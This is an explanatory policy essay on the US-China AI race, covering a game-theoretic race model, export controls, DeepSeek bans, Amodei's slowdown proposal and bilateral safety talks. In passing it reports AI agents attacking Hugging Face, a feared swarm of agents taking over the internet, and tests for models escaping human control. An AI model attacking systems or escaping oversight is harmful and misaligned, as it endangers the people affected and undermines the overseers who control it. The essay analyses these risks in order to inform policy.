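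Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed mathematically how a race could push developers into taking risks. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is:

score = c − s

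The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and its rival has 0.4. The leader stays ahead only if 0.6 minus its own safety is more than 0.4 minus the rival's safety, which means:

leader's safety < 0.2 + rival's safety

If the leader thinks its rival takes no precautions, it must keep its own safety below 0.2, so the chance of a disaster is more than 80 per cent. If it thinks the rival's safety is 0.3, it can raise its own to just under 0.5, and the chance falls to just over 50 per cent. A leader that wrongly believes its rival takes no precautions therefore takes a large, unnecessary extra risk. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a claim about caution can affect a race that began for other reasons.

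The leader can't safely count on the rival staying at 0.3, though, because the rival could win by cutting its precautions slightly. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice. The answer depends on what they call enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, is:

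s = lead ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. Lower enmity lets the leader be safer because the trailing team can win only by making its own AI more dangerous, which isn't worth doing if it finds losing acceptable.

Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. For two completely hostile teams, each with a capability between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67 per cent if both know both capabilities.

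### When does the model fail?

The model assumes that whoever finishes first gets a huge advantage. If a team a few months behind can catch up, it loses less by finishing second and has less reason to skimp on safety. Chinese open models have followed American closed ones fairly closely so far, but that could change if AI begins to improve itself quickly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain "irreversible dominance".

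Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy, engineers or allies. Officials who talk about "winning" AI rarely answer these questions.

Another assumption of the model is that every precaution slows development. Some do, such as the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. But customers want an AI agent that attackers can't hijack, so making one more secure can help a company compete. Carelessness can also cause delays. OpenAI paused training because its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

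Finally, nobody in the model can make the teams follow a rule. A government can do this for companies in its own country, which matters because American companies are also racing one another. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company are equally hostile and know nothing about anyone's capability. With capabilities again between 0 and 1, removing the Chinese company lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 per cent. The two American companies could still cause a disaster by racing each other, so the United States would still need rules for them even if it beat China.

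### The reasons behind American decisions

The table shows whether Chinese carelessness was a stated reason for each main decision or position. "Yes" in the last column means that the stated argument for the policy does not depend on China being careless, not that the policy is wise.

| Decision or position | Main stated reason | Was carelessness a stated reason? | Does the case stand without it? |
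|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | Chinese military power and human rights abuses | No | Yes |
| Bans on DeepSeek in government, from early 2025 | Spying, data security and censorship | Only indirectly | Yes for the app; less clearly for a downloaded model |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | A race with adversaries | No | Yes |
| Amodei's proposal to slow down, September 2026 | Dangers from the most advanced models | No | Yes |
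| Trump's and Johnson's resistance to a slowdown, September 2026 | Keeping the lead over China | No | Yes |
| Bessent's case for keeping the lead, November 2026 | "Dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks | Yes, in effect | Only on other grounds, such as rivalry |

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of burdensome regulation. Vice President JD Vance had said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) treats his remark as a sign that the Trump administration was avoiding the language of safety.

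This reasoning depends on regulation slowing companies down, but not on China being careless. China's experience casts some doubt on whether regulation has that effect. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that China introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. He may somewhat understate the delay, since Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023. Those rules were also mostly about information, and serious tests for weapons or loss of control might take longer.

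When the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it said that China could use them for weapons, military decisions and surveillance. Industry supporters of the controls have also mostly cited rivalry with China. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI.

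In an early 2025 essay quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". Around the same time, he said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests for dangerous information about biological weapons. He could have defended the controls on safety grounds, but he argued mainly about who would lead in AI.

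The government tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

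Trump's other decisions on chips also suggest that safety isn't the main reason. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. His suggestion depends only on the chip's age, but a government worried mainly about careless developers would presumably ask how the buyers test their models.

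Chip controls could still make AI safer by giving American companies more time, if the companies use it well. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the controls may also make the two countries more hostile to each other. If the controls doubled the lead in the model from 0.2 to 0.4 but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. A shortage of chips is also one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which makes misuse harder to stop.

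In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices, mostly because of worries about Chinese spying and data collection. In December 2025 Trump signed a defence policy law that requires the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems but allows waivers for purposes such as research.

The worry about data justifies banning the app, even if DeepSeek's safety testing is excellent. It is a weaker reason to ban a downloaded model that an agency runs on its own computers, because the data needn't go to China. The case for that ban depends more on whether the model is secure. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were much easier to hijack is a strong reason for an agency to avoid them. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, so a ban on every Chinese model would need another justification, such as fear of hidden backdoors. Agencies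 could also require every model, Chinese or not, to pass the same hijacking test.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

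He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His first step was for each leading company to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would report incidents and check both how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they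 could verify compliance.

UK AISI couldn't properly check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, but an evaluator embedded in the company might have been able to. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and the White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

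But evaluators with access may not be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, so Accenture would lose about $200 million a year if Anthropic ended the contract. The magazine also says that METR, which doesn't accept money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. That organisation's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a reason to let someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators, though they don't prove that METR is biased.

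The magazine's broader complaint is that new rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though they might still burden a small company that built one.

Amodei accepts the rivalry argument himself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he wants limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. His stated reason is that authoritarian governments should not build the most powerful AI first, so his case for these measures doesn't depend on Chinese developers being careless.

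The plan depends on the size of the American lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the lead in June at six to nine months. In September Trump said it was at least a year, maybe a year and a half. If Sacks was right, slowing down by a year or two could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or chip controls held it back. If Trump was right, American companies have more time, which makes his opposition to slowing down harder to explain.

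In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace of development. But he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Anthropic would be more convincing if it said how much of its lead it would give up when its evaluators found something alarming.

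### How Washington replied

Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He didn't say that Chinese developers were less careful. The Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he thought winning would itself help to address the risks, but includes no explanation from him of how.

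Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He accepted that AI needed some guardrails and wanted companies to take the lead in making it safer. His argument is almost entirely about rivalry, and it would be no stronger or weaker if Chinese companies were more careful than American ones.

Sacks replied that Altman and Amodei should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and should stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If Sacks is right, competition with China doesn't prevent a company from being careful. But he may have assumed that other American companies would not slow down, and a company that slows down alone could lose customers to them.

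Bessent came closest to the safety argument. On 20 November he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, The Straits Times reports. There is some evidence of the danger, including CrowdStrike's report on hackers' use of DeepSeek and CAISI's findings on weak safeguards. But hackers use American models too, so the reported attacks alone don't show that Chinese developers are less careful.

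A lead helps with defence only if the people defending computer systems can use the better models. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model after the July attack because it couldn't get help from American ones. One security researcher told Axios that he worried about such restrictions because defenders who can't use the best American systems may not see threats coming. Giving defenders access would probably do more for defence than a lead by itself.

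### Is China an excuse?

Thorbecke says America's favourite "but-China" argument is that the United States can't slow down because of its rival. She thinks Chinese safety research undermines this argument, and mentions a Shanghai laboratory that tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of human control. The research is evidence that some people in China care about safety, but it does little to weaken the argument because it doesn't show that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did.

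Bauschard has a better objection. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong. If the United States lost control of its own AI, it would gain little from winning the race.

Some people who warn about China also benefit from the warning. Transformer describes military contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale AI. A company can profit from a true argument, so the financial interest is only a reason to ask for evidence.

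The main reply to the critics is that the United States can't rely on Chinese restraint it has no way to verify. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work, and surveys ways for the two countries to check on each other. The race model supports the worry about unverified restraint. If the leader in the earlier example raised its safety to just under 0.5 because its rival had promised to stay at 0.3, the rival could win by secretly breaking its promise.

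In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up work on technology that would let countries verify agreements even if they don't trust each other. They also want to extend the American lead in AI, to allow more time for managing risks and to strengthen the US position in negotiations. They aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the downsides, and they want to avoid rules that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. An agreement that nobody could verify would create that disadvantage, because the side that kept its word would fall behind.

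China also has trouble verifying American promises, because it can't see inside OpenAI or Anthropic and has little reason to trust evaluators whom those companies pay. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. That was predictable, because his plan combined a slowdown with tighter export controls. The combination may make sense in Washington, but to Beijing it looks like a request to cooperate in falling further behind.

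American voters are more willing than their leaders to slow AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted by josefely, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll doesn't show how many would still want a slowdown if China refused to join it.

### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026, Sheehan proposed a way around the problem of trust, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other did. The two would also share some information about new threats and about how to test for abilities such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. Officials would discuss the more sensitive subjects, and experts outside government could discuss the rest.

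Some of this information could help a rival make its models more capable as well as safer. Sheehan suggests sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

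He doesn't expect the Americans to believe whatever Chinese officials tell them, but he thinks a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. An official who says China tests for loss of control should be able to discuss what the tests measure and what happens when a model fails.

Sheehan also wants to keep chips out of the talks. If China offered to do more about safety only in return for weaker export controls, he says, the Americans should walk away, because half-hearted safety work won't succeed. This is sensible for technical talks, but it means the United States can't offer one of the few things China wants enough to make a large concession for.

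In the race model, sharing information about capabilities can increase the danger, but Sheehan mostly wants to share information about safety. A leader that learned its rival was more careful than it had feared could take more precautions itself, as long as the rival couldn't easily abandon its own. Better testing methods would also help if they made precautions easier to take.

American and Chinese written policies on AI overlap enough to give such talks a subject. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on matters such as telling users how a system works. The documents included Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked, and they aren't evidence of what either country does in practice.

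Parallel work is attractive because it requires little of either government. It would be useful even if China were reckless, since a safer Chinese model is less likely to harm Americans. But requiring so little is also a weakness, because if competition is pushing both countries to take too many risks, self-interest alone won't stop them. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

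### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, before Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to set up a new official dialogue on AI.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could be very useful if, for example, a Chinese company's AI agents attacked an American hospital and officials needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But China's one-page statement gave few details, and Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, as the leader, he was "not looking to open it up".

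Little is public about what happened next. Thorbecke writes that AI safety talks were supposed to take place alongside the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included one line on AI, about communicating more, preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of joint guardrails but didn't describe them, and Bessent reported an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

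By early December, neither government appeared to have published a joint text on AI safety, a list of incidents the channel would cover, or a date for further specialist talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
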